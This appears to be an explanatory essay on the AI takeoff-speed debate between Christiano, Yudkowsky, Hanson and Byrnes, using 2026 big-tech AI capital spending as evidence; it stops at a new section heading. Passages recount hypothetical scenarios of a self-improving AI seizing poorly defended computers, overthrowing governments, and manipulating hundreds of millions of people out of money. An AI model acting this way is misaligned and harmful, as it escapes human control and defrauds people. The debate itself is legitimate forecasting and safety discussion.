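# How fast-takeoff proponents reconcile the AI buildout with a sharp capability jump

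## The AI spending boom and why it was read as a sign of gradual progress

A fast takeoff is a hypothetical period, lasting from hours to about two years, in which artificial intelligence (AI) goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. People who expect one also tend to think that the wider economy will change little before it starts. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan to spend more than $700 billion on data centres, chips and other lasting assets in 2026, largely for AI. Critics of the fast-takeoff view argue that spending this much before the decisive systems exist is what gradual progress should look like. If investors can see powerful AI coming and pay for every step towards it, a sudden jump in ability seems unlikely.

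### What takeoff means

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do essentially any intellectual task a person can. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly everything. Takeoff is the period between the two, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the word in roughly this sense in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. How long takeoff lasts is a separate question from when it begins, so someone can expect AGI to arrive as late as 2060 and still expect takeoff to last only a week.

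The dispute over how long takeoff would last goes back at least to 2008, when the economist Robin Hanson debated Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* recounts that debate and its sequel. Hanson expected something like the Agricultural or Industrial Revolution, with inventions building on one another over decades or centuries. Yudkowsky thought that once researchers had human-like AI, more computing power and the AI's own contributions would make it superintelligent within a few hours to a few years, depending on the starting point.

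That dependence on the starting point causes a lot of confusion. In *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, Tom Davidson measures takeoff from when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to when it could automate 100%. He gives about a 10% chance that this takes under three months, 25% that it takes under a year, 50% under three years and 80% under ten, conditional on AGI arriving by 2100. He calls these numbers unstable, especially the first. Because his measure starts well before human-level AI, a two-year takeoff in Davidson's sense could include a takeoff of a few weeks in Yudkowsky's. A claim that takeoff will be "fast" is therefore hard to interpret unless it specifies a duration and a starting point.

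The best-known definition of a slow takeoff comes from Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who helped develop the technique of training AI on human feedback. His blog essay *Takeoff speeds* (Christiano 2018) calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. This would still be fast by ordinary standards. He expected the whole process to take only a few years, in a world that was changing very quickly, and some early readers complained that the label was misleading. According to Astral Codex Ten, which presents Christiano as the heir to Hanson's side of the argument, he still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

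The two camps differ most clearly over what happens before takeoff. A slow takeoff follows years of growing AI impact, while a fast one, lasting days to about two years, begins in an economy that AI has not yet transformed. In 2018, Christiano described his opponents as picturing a world much like that of 2018, except that someone is about to gain a decisive advantage. A spending boom that has taken over the budgets of the world's richest companies therefore looks like evidence for a slow takeoff, as he expected.

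### How large the boom is

Most of the available figures are for capital spending, which is money spent on lasting assets, rather than revenue from selling AI. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, tracks this spending at Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta. The four spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, which implies about $114 billion in the same quarter of 2025. The 2026 quarter also equaled 84% of their spending in all of 2024, so they spent about $250 billion that year. For 2025, the news report *Big tech has spent $155bn on AI this year* gave a running total after the companies had published their results to June.

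In February, Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech to Spend $650 Billion This Year as AI Race Intensifies* (2026) described the spending forecasts for 2026 as a boom without parallel this century, and said each company expected to spend close to or more than its budgets for the previous three years combined. By October the four had raised the total to between $720 billion and $740 billion. The table's figures are from Fitzgerald, except Microsoft's quarterly figure, which is from Chittum's *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (2026).

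| Company | 2026 plan in January | 2026 plan in October | Spent July to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200bn | $220bn | $78.7bn |
| Alphabet | $175–185bn | $195–205bn | $51.4bn |
| Microsoft | $140bn or more (estimate) | $170bn | $45.2bn |
| Meta | $115–135bn | $135–145bn | $34.9bn |
| Four firms | $640bn or more | $720–740bn | over $210bn |

A fifth company, SpaceX, which now includes Elon Musk's AI developer xAI, plans to spend up to another $88 billion. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) puts the five companies' combined spending at up to $828 billion, using the top of each company's range. For comparison, the United States is spending roughly $1 trillion on defence this fiscal year. Analysts at several banks, including Evercore and Bank of America, expect AI capital spending to reach $1 trillion in 2027.

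The largest technology firms have also committed to spending beyond their annual budgets. The Next Web's *Big Tech holds nearly $2.4 trillion in spending commitments for AI* reports Bloomberg's count of purchase commitments, other contracts and leases at the four largest firms. Alphabet accounted for about $900 billion of that, roughly nine times its figure a year earlier, and Meta for about $700 billion. Axios' *Why Big Tech's AI spending is bigger than you think* (2026) reports a Morgan Stanley analysis that found $1.1 trillion in data-centre leases that have not yet begun at five companies (the same four plus Oracle), and $1.7 trillion in agreed purchases when the chipmakers Nvidia and Broadcom are included. The two counts overlap, so they can't be added together. Alphabet's commitments have since grown. At the end of September, according to Fitzgerald, it had $924 billion in purchase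 commitments and another $152 billion in leases yet to start and other obligations. Some of these firms' payments are years away. Meta, for example, will begin leasing one large site in Texas in 2028 and another in Louisiana in 2029.

The firms' AI revenue is harder to isolate, because most of them sell AI through cloud divisions that also rent out ordinary computing. Chittum reports that Google Cloud's revenue more than doubled in the third quarter and that revenue from Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, rose 48%. Microsoft's finance chief said that demand still exceeds supply. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors that its cloud business could grow by more than 40% in each of the next two years and reach a trillion dollars of annual revenue within five to ten years. Meta was more guarded. It described its Muse AI as very costly to run for now, and expects a tenfold gain in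 efficiency over the next year to help make it profitable once it brings in revenue.

Four of the five companies that Quiroz-Gutierrez covers, all but Microsoft, nonetheless spent more on capital investment in the third quarter than the cash their operations brought in. Free cash flow at the original four, the operating cash left after capital spending, fell 70% in a year, to about $62 billion over the latest twelve months. Alphabet's shares dropped almost 13% the day after it reported, wiping out $500 billion of market value.

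### A guess from 2021

These numbers matter to the takeoff debate because Christiano gave rough estimates before the boom started. He and Yudkowsky met on a Discord server on September 14, 2021 to discuss their disagreement, according to *MIRI conversations technology forecasting and gradualism*. Christiano defended what that summary describes as a continuous ramping up of both investment and capabilities. He guessed that the world was spending on the order of $10 billion a year on AI research and development, and about $100 billion on research into computer hardware. He expected something more like trillions by the time of a takeoff.

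The four firms' capital budgets for 2026 come to more than seventy times the $10 billion that Christiano thought the whole world was spending on AI research in 2021. That ratio overstates the support for his forecast, because data centres mostly run finished models for paying customers or host software unrelated to AI. Amazon's total also includes its other businesses. Of the $78.7 billion it spent in the third quarter, $51.1 billion went to the cloud division. But even if only a tenth of the four firms' budgets went to AI research, the sum would still be seven times Christiano's estimate for 2021.

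Christiano also described what he would count as things getting "crazy" in the years before a takeoff. Google would be spending hundreds of billions of dollars on automating AI research. Chip manufacturing would expand massively and bid up the price of its inputs, and speculation in AI companies would channel a significant fraction of world output into the field. Alphabet plans to spend about $200 billion in 2026, which is on the scale he described, but the money is for infrastructure behind all of its AI and cloud products, not just for automating AI research. Yudkowsky asked him whether the trillions would be invested in hope of profit or out of profits already made. Christiano answered that it would be largely in hope, though he thought revenues would probably be in the trillions too. Companies are now investing in hope of profit, as he expected, but revenues have not reached the trillions.

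### The argument from investment

Christiano's case for a slow takeoff has several strands, and the one that concerns money runs in four steps.

AGI could arrive suddenly if it emerged as a by-product of other work, at a time when nobody was paying for it directly. Christiano thought this unlikely because he expected people "to see AGI coming and to invest heavily". That forecast has held up very well, although companies do not present their spending to shareholders as a race to AGI. Fitzgerald found no mention of superintelligence in the latest results from Amazon or Google, whose executives talked about customers waiting for cloud capacity. The money has come early, but largely because present-day AI sells. This arguably fits Christiano's argument even better than foresight would, since the next step in that argument is about the value of imperfect systems.

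That step holds that a slightly worse version of any powerful AI will come first, and that it will already be worth a great deal. The worse version is easier to figure out, so somebody generally builds it earlier. Christiano thought that an AI slightly less capable than an incredibly intelligent one would still transform the world, with economic growth nearly as fast and military power nearly as great. He told Yudkowsky in 2021 that if some system could improve itself to overwhelming power in a day, then years earlier another system could have done the same in a month, and that earlier system would have been the one to do it. His example was software that helps programmers. He considered Codex, an early code-writing model that OpenAI had just released, nearly useless. He predicted that poor coding assistants would be followed by slightly better ones, with income climbing quickly to a starting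 level below $10 million a year and then doubling annually.

The third step concerns investors, and it applies one argument repeatedly. Suppose a group can raise some sum, $X, to train an AI that could take over the world. Christiano argued that it was then almost certainly worthwhile for someone else to raise $X/2 six months earlier and train an AI that could merely transform the world, because the owner would enjoy six months of absurd profits before the larger project finished. If X is $100 billion, somebody should have spent $50 billion on the lesser system six months earlier. The same reasoning applies to that project, which gives $25 billion a year before the end and about $6 billion two years before. Christiano does not carry the calculation back this far, but extending his argument gives a series of growing investments in which every project pays for itself and prepares for a bigger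 one. He made the same point about military power. If the final system would give its owner a decisive military advantage, a cheaper and earlier one should give a fairly large advantage, which its owner could use to seize the final project.

The argument for gradual progress depends on how much value a system built with half the money would have. If it would have most of the full system's value, or even a tenth, investors have a reason to fund smaller systems first. They have no such reason if a system just short of some threshold is worth almost nothing, which Yudkowsky thinks is common. One of his examples, which Astral Codex Ten quotes, is Bitcoin. Nobody launched a currency a year earlier with 95% of Bitcoin's ideas and a tenth of its transactions.

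Christiano's fourth step is an answer of sorts to that. He argued that large, cheap improvements exist mostly where few people have looked for them. He granted to Yudkowsky that individual AI projects find huge gains all the time, for example by fixing a basic fault in a training method, but said the best projects in the world rarely do, because they have already made the easy improvements. He is not surprised when research produces something worth less than it cost, or even ten times more in a case picked out afterwards for its success. Returns out of all proportion to the spending do surprise him, and he expects them to become rarer as a technology grows more important and attracts more people. The field then looks more like an industry than like invention. His examples of technologies that had developed this way included computers, semiconductors, aeroplanes, rockets, cars, trains, solar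 panels and genome sequencing.

The human brain is a difficult case for this view. Chimpanzees and humans are close relatives, but only humans build nuclear reactors. According to Astral Codex Ten, the number of neurons roughly quadrupled from rhesus monkey to chimpanzee and again from chimpanzee to human. The first increase changed little, but the second was enough for humans to take over the world. If AI develops like that, enlarging an unremarkable system once more might produce a sharp jump in capability. Christiano responded that evolution selected chimpanzees for success at being chimpanzees, not for engineering ability, so a simple change that would have made them far better at designing tools could go unused for millions of years. Astral Codex Ten compares this to a company that makes brilliant products but forgets to set up a sales department. When it opens one, sales jump from almost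 nothing to millions, more because of the earlier neglect than because of the new staff. AI developers, by contrast, badly want useful systems and spend heavily on them, so any easy change that makes a system much more useful should get made as soon as someone can make it.

Yudkowsky agreed that developers are aiming at generality in a way that evolution was not, and that the curve should look somewhat different as a result, but he did not accept that it must be smooth. He still took the human case to show that a small addition to a chimpanzee-like design can open up an enormous range of abilities at once, and he saw nothing in Christiano's reply to rule out AI researchers stumbling on a similar addition. Christiano has the stronger argument on the narrow point, since the analogy loses much of its force once someone is optimising for generality, but weakening the analogy does not show that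 jumps will not happen.

### AlphaGo and the single programmer

The example Yudkowsky and Christiano argued over longest was AlphaGo, a program built by Google's AI laboratory DeepMind to play the board game Go. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players in the world, years before most experts had expected a machine to do so. Yudkowsky saw this as a clear case of AI breaking its trend. Christiano thought Yudkowsky was overestimating the size of the break and, more importantly, missing its cause.

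Christiano compared the size of AlphaGo's improvement with the earlier trend. Go players measure differences in strength in stones, the head start a stronger player gives a weaker one. Programs gained about one stone a year from 1980 to 2015, and the best programs of 2012 played like a good amateur. DeepMind estimated that the version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion Fan Hui, about four years later, was four or five stones stronger than those 2012 programs. One of those stones came from using more computing power during play. That gain was close to the old trend. Progress then outpaced the trend as DeepMind kept improving the system, and its 2017 successor was about eight stones stronger still.

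Yudkowsky distrusted stones as a measure. He said that people can always find, in hindsight, some measure that makes a surprise look predictable, and that the obvious measure was Elo, the rating system used in chess. Christiano replied that he had only converted Elo into stones, and he redid the calculation in Elo. Programs had been gaining about 200 points a year, and the 2017 system was about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012, which amounts to sixteen years of progress in about five. He lowered the figure to account for better hardware and for self-play's tendency to exaggerate ratings, and his best guess was that the system had arrived ten years ahead of schedule. He had started the discussion at five or six years, and he acknowledged that the change was a sizeable concession.

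However, his explanation of the cause did not change. Before DeepMind, hardly anyone had put money into computer Go. Zen, one of the leading programs, was mostly the work of a single programmer. DeepMind brought a large team, far more engineering effort than any earlier attempt and radically more computing power. In a few years it made the progress that a better-funded field would have made long before. Christiano uses the phrase "pull an AlphaGo" for what happens when the best work in a field passes from an individual to a big laboratory. The effort put into Go rose sharply, but playing strength may have increased quite steadily with that effort.

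This is why he thought AlphaGo a poor guide to how superintelligence would arrive. A field can move from a lone programmer to a large laboratory only once. He told Yudkowsky that anyone attempting a similar jump with AGI would be competing with an industry that had already invested trillions in research, and no newcomer could multiply that effort a hundredfold. He added that a field of well-funded laboratories would be enough to prevent an AlphaGo-sized jump, even without trillions in investment. AI met that condition some time ago. Morales, in *Big tech spends more than USD1 trillion on AI infrastructure*, puts spending on infrastructure alone at more than a trillion dollars.

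### Two claims in one argument

Christiano's argument combines two separate claims. The first is that people will spend heavily on AI while it is still far from its decisive form, and the second is that heavy spending makes progress smooth. In 2021, he said his view predicted that things are easier to improve when people have not spent much on them, and he called it "a separate prediction" that people would spend a great deal on every relevant technology.

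The boom is excellent evidence for Christiano's 2018 claim that people would invest heavily before AGI, which he made when the sums were tiny by present standards. It is very little evidence about whether progress is smooth, because capital spending measures what goes into AI development, not what comes out. To measure smoothness, Christiano suggested tracking how much computing power a given task requires from year to year, or holding resources fixed and tracking the quality of the results.

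The historical examples that Christiano and Yudkowsky debated show that heavy investment and gradual progress don't always go together. Go programs improved steadily by a stone a year for thirty-five years with almost no investment, and the trend broke when the money arrived. With the atomic bomb, heavy spending was followed by a new kind of weapon. Christiano called the bomb the most extreme case he found plausible for AI, and he pointed out that the spending explained much of it, since the Manhattan Project took years and tens of billions of dollars in a country responsible for about 35% of the world's munitions spending. That is fair, but the spending did not produce a series of slightly weaker atomic bombs first.

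Go also suggests that the pace of investment matters as well as its level. A field that is only now becoming rich may still have many easy gains, which a field that has long been rich should have mostly used up. AI is somewhere between the two. Christiano said his view would move towards Yudkowsky's if people went from $100 billion of research in all of history to $1 trillion in a single year. The present boom is much less abrupt. By Fitzgerald's count, the four largest spenders have now put more than $2 trillion into capital assets over their lifetimes, about $1.5 trillion of it before 2026, so this year's budgets add roughly half as much again to everything they had spent before. In Christiano's scenario, a single year adds ten times the previous total. Still, the four firms' spending has nearly tripled since 2024, and Jassy conceded that it would be more convenient to spread Amazon's share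 of it over 25 years.

Christiano predicted that investment in AI would rise rapidly and that AI would gradually become more valuable across many industries. In 2021 he tried to work out what Yudkowsky would say if all of this came true. He suggested that perhaps "those things happen, and then one day the AI explodes", in which case an opponent could accept his whole forecast and still disagree with him.

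## What fast-takeoff proponents predicted about investment

Some defenders of fast takeoff accept that the AI boom is real but argue that the spending can't count against them, because nobody on their side ever predicted that investors would stay away from AI. Christiano outlined this position for them. The written record, which goes back to 2008, supports their literal claim about what was predicted. But Yudkowsky also gave reasons to expect AI to earn and attract much less money than it has. In 2021, when Christiano described a world with trillions of dollars of AI investment and revenue, Yudkowsky said his own model came close to ruling it out.

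### The 2008 debate

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects the blog posts from Hanson and Yudkowsky's 2008 argument, along with some later material. Hanson opened with a thought experiment in which a company called UberTool asks a venture capitalist to fund a set of tools that improve one another. The company plans to spend millions, keep its main improvements to itself, and emerge only when its costs are low enough to dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance. Yudkowsky answered that UberTool would have to look like a much larger innovation than farming. He added that he would distrust an UberTool that talked about discounted cash flows and return on investment, because people who really believed in such a tool wouldn't act that way. He was describing how a serious project would behave, not how much money investors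 would offer it.

The two men then discussed what allows one competitor to get far ahead of the others. Hanson listed factors, and Yudkowsky said he agreed with all of them (Hanson later extended the list). According to the list, results vary more when some competitors have more resources than others and when everyone spends more before the results come in, but having more competitors shrinks the leader's margin over the runner-up. On this account, heavy spending can widen or narrow the gap between projects, depending on whether it pays for more effort by each competitor or for more competitors. Christiano later argued, much less equivocally, that investment removes large gains.

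Yudkowsky's main prediction, stated on 1 December 2008, was a "fast, local increase in capability", which he nicknamed FOOM. He meant that the increase would take "weeks or hours rather than years or decades" and would happen inside a single project. Hanson objected mostly to the claim that it would be local. He asked readers to imagine a large community of AI developers with real customers, common standards and shared content. The whole AI sector might grow very quickly in that world, but he found it hard to see how one project could get far ahead of the rest. Yudkowsky did not argue that the customers would be missing, but he had argued a few days earlier that AIs built to different designs would struggle to exchange improvements, so each would keep most of its own gains.

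Yudkowsky's forecast left room for years of expensive development before the jump, although people often remember him as predicting that an AI would go from nothing to everything in a week. That impression comes partly from Hanson's summaries, which described an AI growing "from weak and unnoticed to so strong it takes over the world" within a few weeks, and later put the growth at more than twenty factors of ten in about a week. Yudkowsky said that this didn't sound right. He expected "some number of years to push the AI up to a critical point", then two to six factors of ten before it had advanced nanotechnology, and more after that. On 11 December he wrote that his core argument would still hold if the FOOM took two years. Hanson pointed out that if the AI became visible after one year, the world would have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered that keeping a project secure for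 two years would be difficult but was hardly unheard-of. Neither man discussed who would pay for the years of development.

Yudkowsky's writing about hardware suggests that he didn't expect AI to cost much to build. He suspected that a mind roughly as formidable as a human's could run on a desktop computer from 2008, or maybe even one from 1996, though he called this a very rough estimate. He also thought a small group of programmers would be enough to teach a well-designed AI at first, and that it could then learn from a huge pool of electronic data.

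In one of Yudkowsky's 2008 scenarios, an AI running on a thousand processors is improving itself, but so slowly that its next set of changes will take fifty years. It needs far more computing power to speed up. It might seize poorly defended computers on the internet, or it might find "an application for which there is effectively unlimited demand" and rent huge amounts of computing power, using half of it to pay the bills. Yudkowsky could therefore already imagine an AI with enormous revenue before the jump. But in his example the AI is already improving itself when the money arrives, and the money comes from its customers, not from investors who have spent years building data centres in advance.

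Another of Yudkowsky's 2008 scenarios looks much more like what has happened. Programmers with only partial insight build a mind that does many tasks well but can't redesign itself. The researchers improve it fairly smoothly, perhaps to average human ability, and it may already be using "huge amounts of available hardware". This describes the large language models behind today's chatbots well, at least in their first years, and helps explain why they cost so much. Yudkowsky considered the scenario less likely than a self-improving AI but did not rule it out, and he said it would count against him to some degree if it happened. His analysis excluded only a further step, in which researchers push the same mind past the level of a very smart human and it keeps improving smoothly without ever undergoing an intelligence explosion.

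### The team in the basement

The best-known image of fast takeoff, "a brain in a box in a basement", comes from a live debate between Yudkowsky and Hanson at the trading firm Jane Street in June 2011. Yudkowsky, who said he had stolen the phrase from someone else, pictured a team much like the would-be AI projects of the time. The team would acquire some deep insights, combine them with published research, and go down to their basement to create an AI smart enough to reprogram itself. He guessed that the field needed about ten more major insights, definitely more than one and probably fewer than a hundred. Hanson compared this to Captain Nemo inventing a whole submarine technology on an island with a couple of helpers. Hanson gave the scenario a small chance but thought somebody should work on it anyway.

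The debate motion was about how much of the future the first movers would dominate, compared with the first movers in farming and industry. Neither speaker forecast what the rest of the world would be spending on AI by then. A team in a basement could win whether the rest of the world spent nothing on AI or trillions on inferior methods, but it would have much more trouble if the best AI were mainly the one with the most computing power. Yudkowsky treated insight as the scarce input, so his readers had little reason to expect leading laboratories to need data centres on today's scale.

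That assumption has aged badly. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a retrospective that grades the predictions from the 2008 debate, found that the two men's positions differed somewhat from the ones people remember. One reader argued in the comments that Yudkowsky had greatly overrated algorithms and hard thinking compared with getting more resources. That seems a fair criticism of his view of what a winning project needs, but it doesn't show that he expected investors to ignore the field.

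He also didn't treat it as settled that a single project would win. *New report*, the 2013 announcement of his technical paper on the subject, lists among the paper's topics whether to expect a FOOM in one project or across the whole economy.

### What Yudkowsky allowed for in 2021

The conversation between Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) contains much more about money. Earlier that day, Yudkowsky had commented on Christiano's essay, and he was mostly indifferent to the passage about AGI arriving as a by-product. "I never expected AGI to be a side-effect", he wrote, except in the sense that other work would produce useful technology along the way. He expected an explicit AGI project because he thought it easier to build AGI on purpose than by accident. Defenders can fairly cite this, but Christiano had predicted both that people would see AGI coming and that they would invest heavily. Yudkowsky's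 answer covers only whether people would build AGI deliberately, and a deliberate project could still be small.

In the same comments, however, he imagined an exciting result persuading a company's board to stake $100 million on a larger version of the system. That amount now looks tiny, since Alphabet's capital budget for 2026 is about two thousand times larger. But the sequence is familiar, with a company betting on making a promising system bigger rather than investors staying away.

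When Christiano asked whether it would be surprising if AI were a pretty big deal in ten years without any sign of AGI, Yudkowsky said it would be only mildly surprising. He said that by then they might see self-driving cars, a "super Codex", and a hundred-billion-dollar AI companion industry, among other things. He later added that there could be "a trillion bucks in what looks like AI R&D" and the system that ended the world might still be an odd prototype off to one side.

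The next day he went a little further and allowed that the road to AGI might be one that had already made earlier investors rich and now had dozens of competitors chasing a gold rush. He could even imagine, with somewhat less confidence, that AGI lay in the exact direction everyone was running. These passages count against the claim that the fast-takeoff view ruled out an AI boom. But he was only entertaining possibilities, and an exchange from an hour before midnight shows more clearly what he expected.

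### What he thought was prohibited

Christiano predicted trillions of dollars of investment before takeoff, and probably trillions in revenue. Yudkowsky replied that all of this sounded "pretty darn prohibited" on his model. He hoped they could find something earlier to bet on.

Yudkowsky's economic argument for this concerned regulation. As he told Christiano, the main way to get rapidly rising investment in AI was for AI to make huge profits "without that being effectively bureaucratically prohibited". He thought the modern economy rewards cleverness only when there is enough of it to get around the rules. A slightly better version of e-gold, an early digital currency, would have been useless because e-gold was already illegal. Bitcoin held off regulators long enough to reach a trillion dollars, and so drew in vast amounts of electricity and computing hardware. Better aeroplanes and medical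 technology would run into regulatory costs, and better houses would be illegal to build. He asked where that left room for a general AI revolution, unless the AI was powerful enough to overthrow governments. Astral Codex Ten reports a starker version of his argument, apparently meant seriously, in which self-driving cars might still not be on sale to ordinary people when AI ends the world, because the cars need government approval.

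Christiano answered that AI could help people build factories, solar panels, robots, semiconductors, mining equipment, power lines, computers "and the 100 other things that go in datacenters". Some jurisdictions might refuse to build them, but he thought it unlikely that the whole world would. He also asked whether Yudkowsky denied that investment in AI was already rising rapidly, or had a higher threshold in mind. Yudkowsky didn't say. Instead he described a scenario in which a copied version of GPT-5 talks hundreds of millions of people into giving away much of their income before regulators can stop it. AI would then be making trillions, and investors would put in corresponding amounts. He made clear that this was not his main prediction.

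Companies have done much of the spending in Christiano's scenario but have not earned the revenue. A defender of Yudkowsky could therefore argue that the world he called prohibited doesn't exist yet. Yudkowsky objected to trillions in investment, and about 15 minutes later he wondered why Christiano insisted on that much, when many companies investing "mere hundreds of billions" ought to satisfy the forecast. Annual spending is still in the hundreds of billions, so the defence is accurate, but it may no longer hold next year if the banks' forecasts are right.

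His reasoning has held up less well than his numbers. He expected investment to follow AI profits, and regulation to limit those profits. But companies with huge advertising, retail and cloud businesses started spending well before AI could repay them, and the first AI products to sell in volume were chatbots and coding assistants, which needed almost no regulatory approval. He had partly noticed this exception when he and Christiano discussed which kind of AI product might see its income jump, saying he would bet on "a relatively unregulated industry like Codex" or AI companions. If he had followed that thought further, he might have concluded that software alone could set off an enormous boom.

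The strongest evidence against the denial comes from the following day. Yudkowsky argued that Christiano was imagining a future in which AI research had become drastically unlike that of 2021, with many powerful competitors already investing in every profitable path. He accepted that this could happen, but said Christiano had "some significant explaining to do" if he claimed to know that it would. Within about five years, Christiano turned out to be right about the amount of competing investment. That doesn't settle whether the money is going down the right path, which Yudkowsky doubted at least as strongly.

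### The conservation-of-energy defence

Proponents can also abandon Yudkowsky's remarks altogether and make the more ambitious reply that a theory of fast takeoff makes no prediction about investment or revenue in the years before takeoff, so no amount of either could count against it. Christiano had already complained to Yudkowsky in 2021 that it was hard to tell what Yudkowsky's model prohibited, because it predicted crazy events at the end and none beforehand.

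Christiano returned to the complaint in a later online exchange with Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who thinks a fast takeoff is probable. He guessed that general-purpose AI systems would earn about $1 billion in 2023 and that the figure would grow quickly. He assumed that a believer in fast takeoff would expect AI's yearly impact before takeoff to fall between $10 million and $10 trillion, with each tenfold step equally likely. Every step that AI passed without a takeoff would then make the view less probable. He thought its defenders were not admitting this.

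Byrnes rejected the procedure. He thought large language models were not early versions of AGI, so in his view Christiano was asking how much money some other kind of software would make. He compared this to asking what conservation of energy predicts about the half-life of tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen. The law doesn't determine the half-life, and it would be absurd to treat that as a prediction of anything from a femtosecond to the lifetime of the universe, then mark the law down once someone measures the real value. A physicist who believes in conservation of energy can estimate the half-life only by using other beliefs about nuclear physics. Byrnes would likewise estimate language models' revenue from what they can do and the size of the markets they might enter, and a wrong estimate would not lower his confidence in fast takeoff.

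Christiano replied that the comparison fails once someone makes a claim about takeoff speed. If systems short of AGI transform the world before AGI appears, takeoff was slow, whatever happens afterwards. Anyone who predicts a fast takeoff is therefore predicting that "non-AGI systems aren't going to transform the world prior to AGI". He thought the one realistic way around this was to expect AGI so soon that earlier systems won't have time to grow large, which requires no view about how useful they would eventually have become.

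Byrnes conceded the point and restated his position. He expected that AI would not change the world as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution unless it became importantly different from today's language models. Those models might become as important as the internet or the car and then level off. Christiano asked where they would level off, and on what principle an impact of $1 trillion was possible but $10 trillion was not. Byrnes had no firm answer. He argued instead that the early revenue was uninformative because anyone could have predicted it. People had used crude machine translation since the 1990s, and translation alone was reportedly a $60 billion industry, so he said it had long been obvious that AI short of AGI could earn a billion dollars. Christiano did not find it at all obvious that a system trained to imitate human writing could handle customer support, write marketing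 copy and help software engineers.

This rests on a distinction between weak and strong cognition. Some people take intelligence to mean knowing how to do many things, but Byrnes takes it to mean being able to work out how to do something new. He thought that language models were very good at recombining existing human concepts. They could also invent a few new concepts and correct some of their own mistakes, but not reliably enough to repeat the process indefinitely. A system that could keep building on its own discoveries would soon far exceed human ability. If he is right, revenue mostly measures weak cognition, while the theory of fast takeoff is about strong cognition. He pointed out that pocket calculators also automate mental work, but nobody treats their sales as a sign of approaching superintelligence.

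Christiano answered that a determined person could keep saying "it's not real strong cognition" about each new achievement until the end of the world. This is a serious problem for the defence, because the distinction is useful only if it excludes some achievement in advance. Byrnes did offer something of the kind when he said he expected language models to level off at a point where they mainly assist skilled people rather than replace them, though he added that he could be totally wrong. His claim is about capability, so people can test it against what AI systems do, and it is much easier to disprove than a general statement that revenue is irrelevant.

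The comparison with tritium also omits that fast takeoff has a rival theory whose best-known advocate, Christiano, predicted a surge of investment. Conservation of energy has no rival that correctly predicted the half-life in advance. A boom of this size supports Christiano's view if it would otherwise have been surprising, but supports it very little if it was always likely once AI became useful, as Byrnes's translation example implies. Saying that fast takeoff makes no prediction about investment doesn't settle which of these is true.

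### How people graded the predictions in 2025

In 2025, an online discussion of an old diagram about AI's rise through human levels of intelligence turned into an argument about what Yudkowsky and the people around him had predicted. One participant thought the diagram might still prove accurate. The best language models had barely reasoned until December 2024, and eight months later two systems based on them had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. (Models have gone far beyond that since.) The participant argued that if AI went from there to superhuman ability within a few years, the jump would surely count as short.

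A former employee of Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) disagreed, having understood him at the time to be making the much stronger claim that AI would go from almost totally incapable of intellectual work to able to overpower humanity within days, weeks or months. The former employee said that many forecasts by people around MIRI made sense only on that assumption. Another participant quoted Yudkowsky's "weeks or hours" from 2008 and cited the blogger Scott Alexander, who had once illustrated a hard takeoff with an AI that is as smart as a cow on 1 January and is building a ring around the sun by 1 February.

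These recollections oversimplify the 2008 position, since Yudkowsky had allowed for years of work before the critical point and for a FOOM of up to two years. They still matter for the argument about investment, because if AI is nearly useless at intellectual work until a few weeks before it becomes overwhelming, companies will have little to sell and little reason to order data centres years ahead. Anyone who held that version of the view should have been surprised by the boom, even if they had never written about investment.

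One commenter reread part of the 2021 conversation and, in a quick grading, put Christiano mildly ahead because he had predicted more investment, revenue and impact before AGI and a smoother improvement in coding. The comparison was difficult, the commenter said, partly because Yudkowsky had mostly declined to make confident predictions. Yudkowsky won a separate bet about the Mathematical Olympiad. The same commenter judged Christiano wrong about the chipmaker Nvidia, since he had expected competition to erode its profit margins and its shares to fall behind those of other companies exposed to AI. Yudkowsky had remarked in 2021 that Nvidia's tenfold markup seemed a "pretty un-Paul-ish state of affairs". Nvidia is a small point in Yudkowsky's favour, because it suggests that large sums of money don't always erode a leader's advantage quickly.

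In 2025, Byrnes published a defence of sudden takeoff, acknowledging that most AI safety researchers now considered it extraordinarily unlikely or already disproved. One reader thought it very unlikely but not disproved, and argued that the massive investment in AI should move people somewhat towards expecting a slower takeoff. The reader said that the sudden-takeoff view implies almost nothing about investment or the economic impact of earlier AI systems, but that Yudkowsky himself had predicted those systems would have no economic impact.

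### The people and the theory

Yudkowsky never wrote down a prediction that AI would be short of investment, although critics attribute that forecast to the fast-takeoff camp. He could imagine AI becoming a hundred-billion-dollar industry. But he did expect regulation to hold back AI's profits until shortly before the end of the world, and he expected investment to depend on those profits. He also thought for years that a small team with modest hardware was a likely winner. The boom counts against him on both profit-driven investment and small teams, and it should lower confidence in his other judgements about how AI develops inside a real economy.

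A person can abandon both of these beliefs and still think that AI will cross some threshold and then improve explosively, which is roughly Byrnes's view. A fast takeoff does require a limit on how much AI changes the world beforehand, but capital spending is a poor measure of that change. A half-built data centre has affected chip prices and its owner's accounts, but it hasn't yet done anyone's work. Christiano has suggested that costs may be a more reliable measure than revenue, because revenue depends on which transactions take place inside a single firm. That would make sense if the industry were reinvesting what its AI already produced, but while companies are still spending in the hope of future profit, their costs mostly reflect what they expect AI to do. Revenue in the trillions would threaten the theory in a way that the spending so far does not, because it would show that customers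 already relied on AI for a large share of the world's work.

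## The reply that most of the money is not on the path to the jump

A field can attract enormous investment while almost none of it goes to the decisive idea. If AI is such a field, the boom mostly reflects what people will pay for chatbots and coding assistants, and is weak evidence about how suddenly a different kind of AI might arrive. Yudkowsky made this argument in 2021, when the boom had barely begun. Byrnes has since developed it into a much more specific forecast, in which the first superintelligence needs too little computing power to require the data centres.

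### Prototypes and secrets

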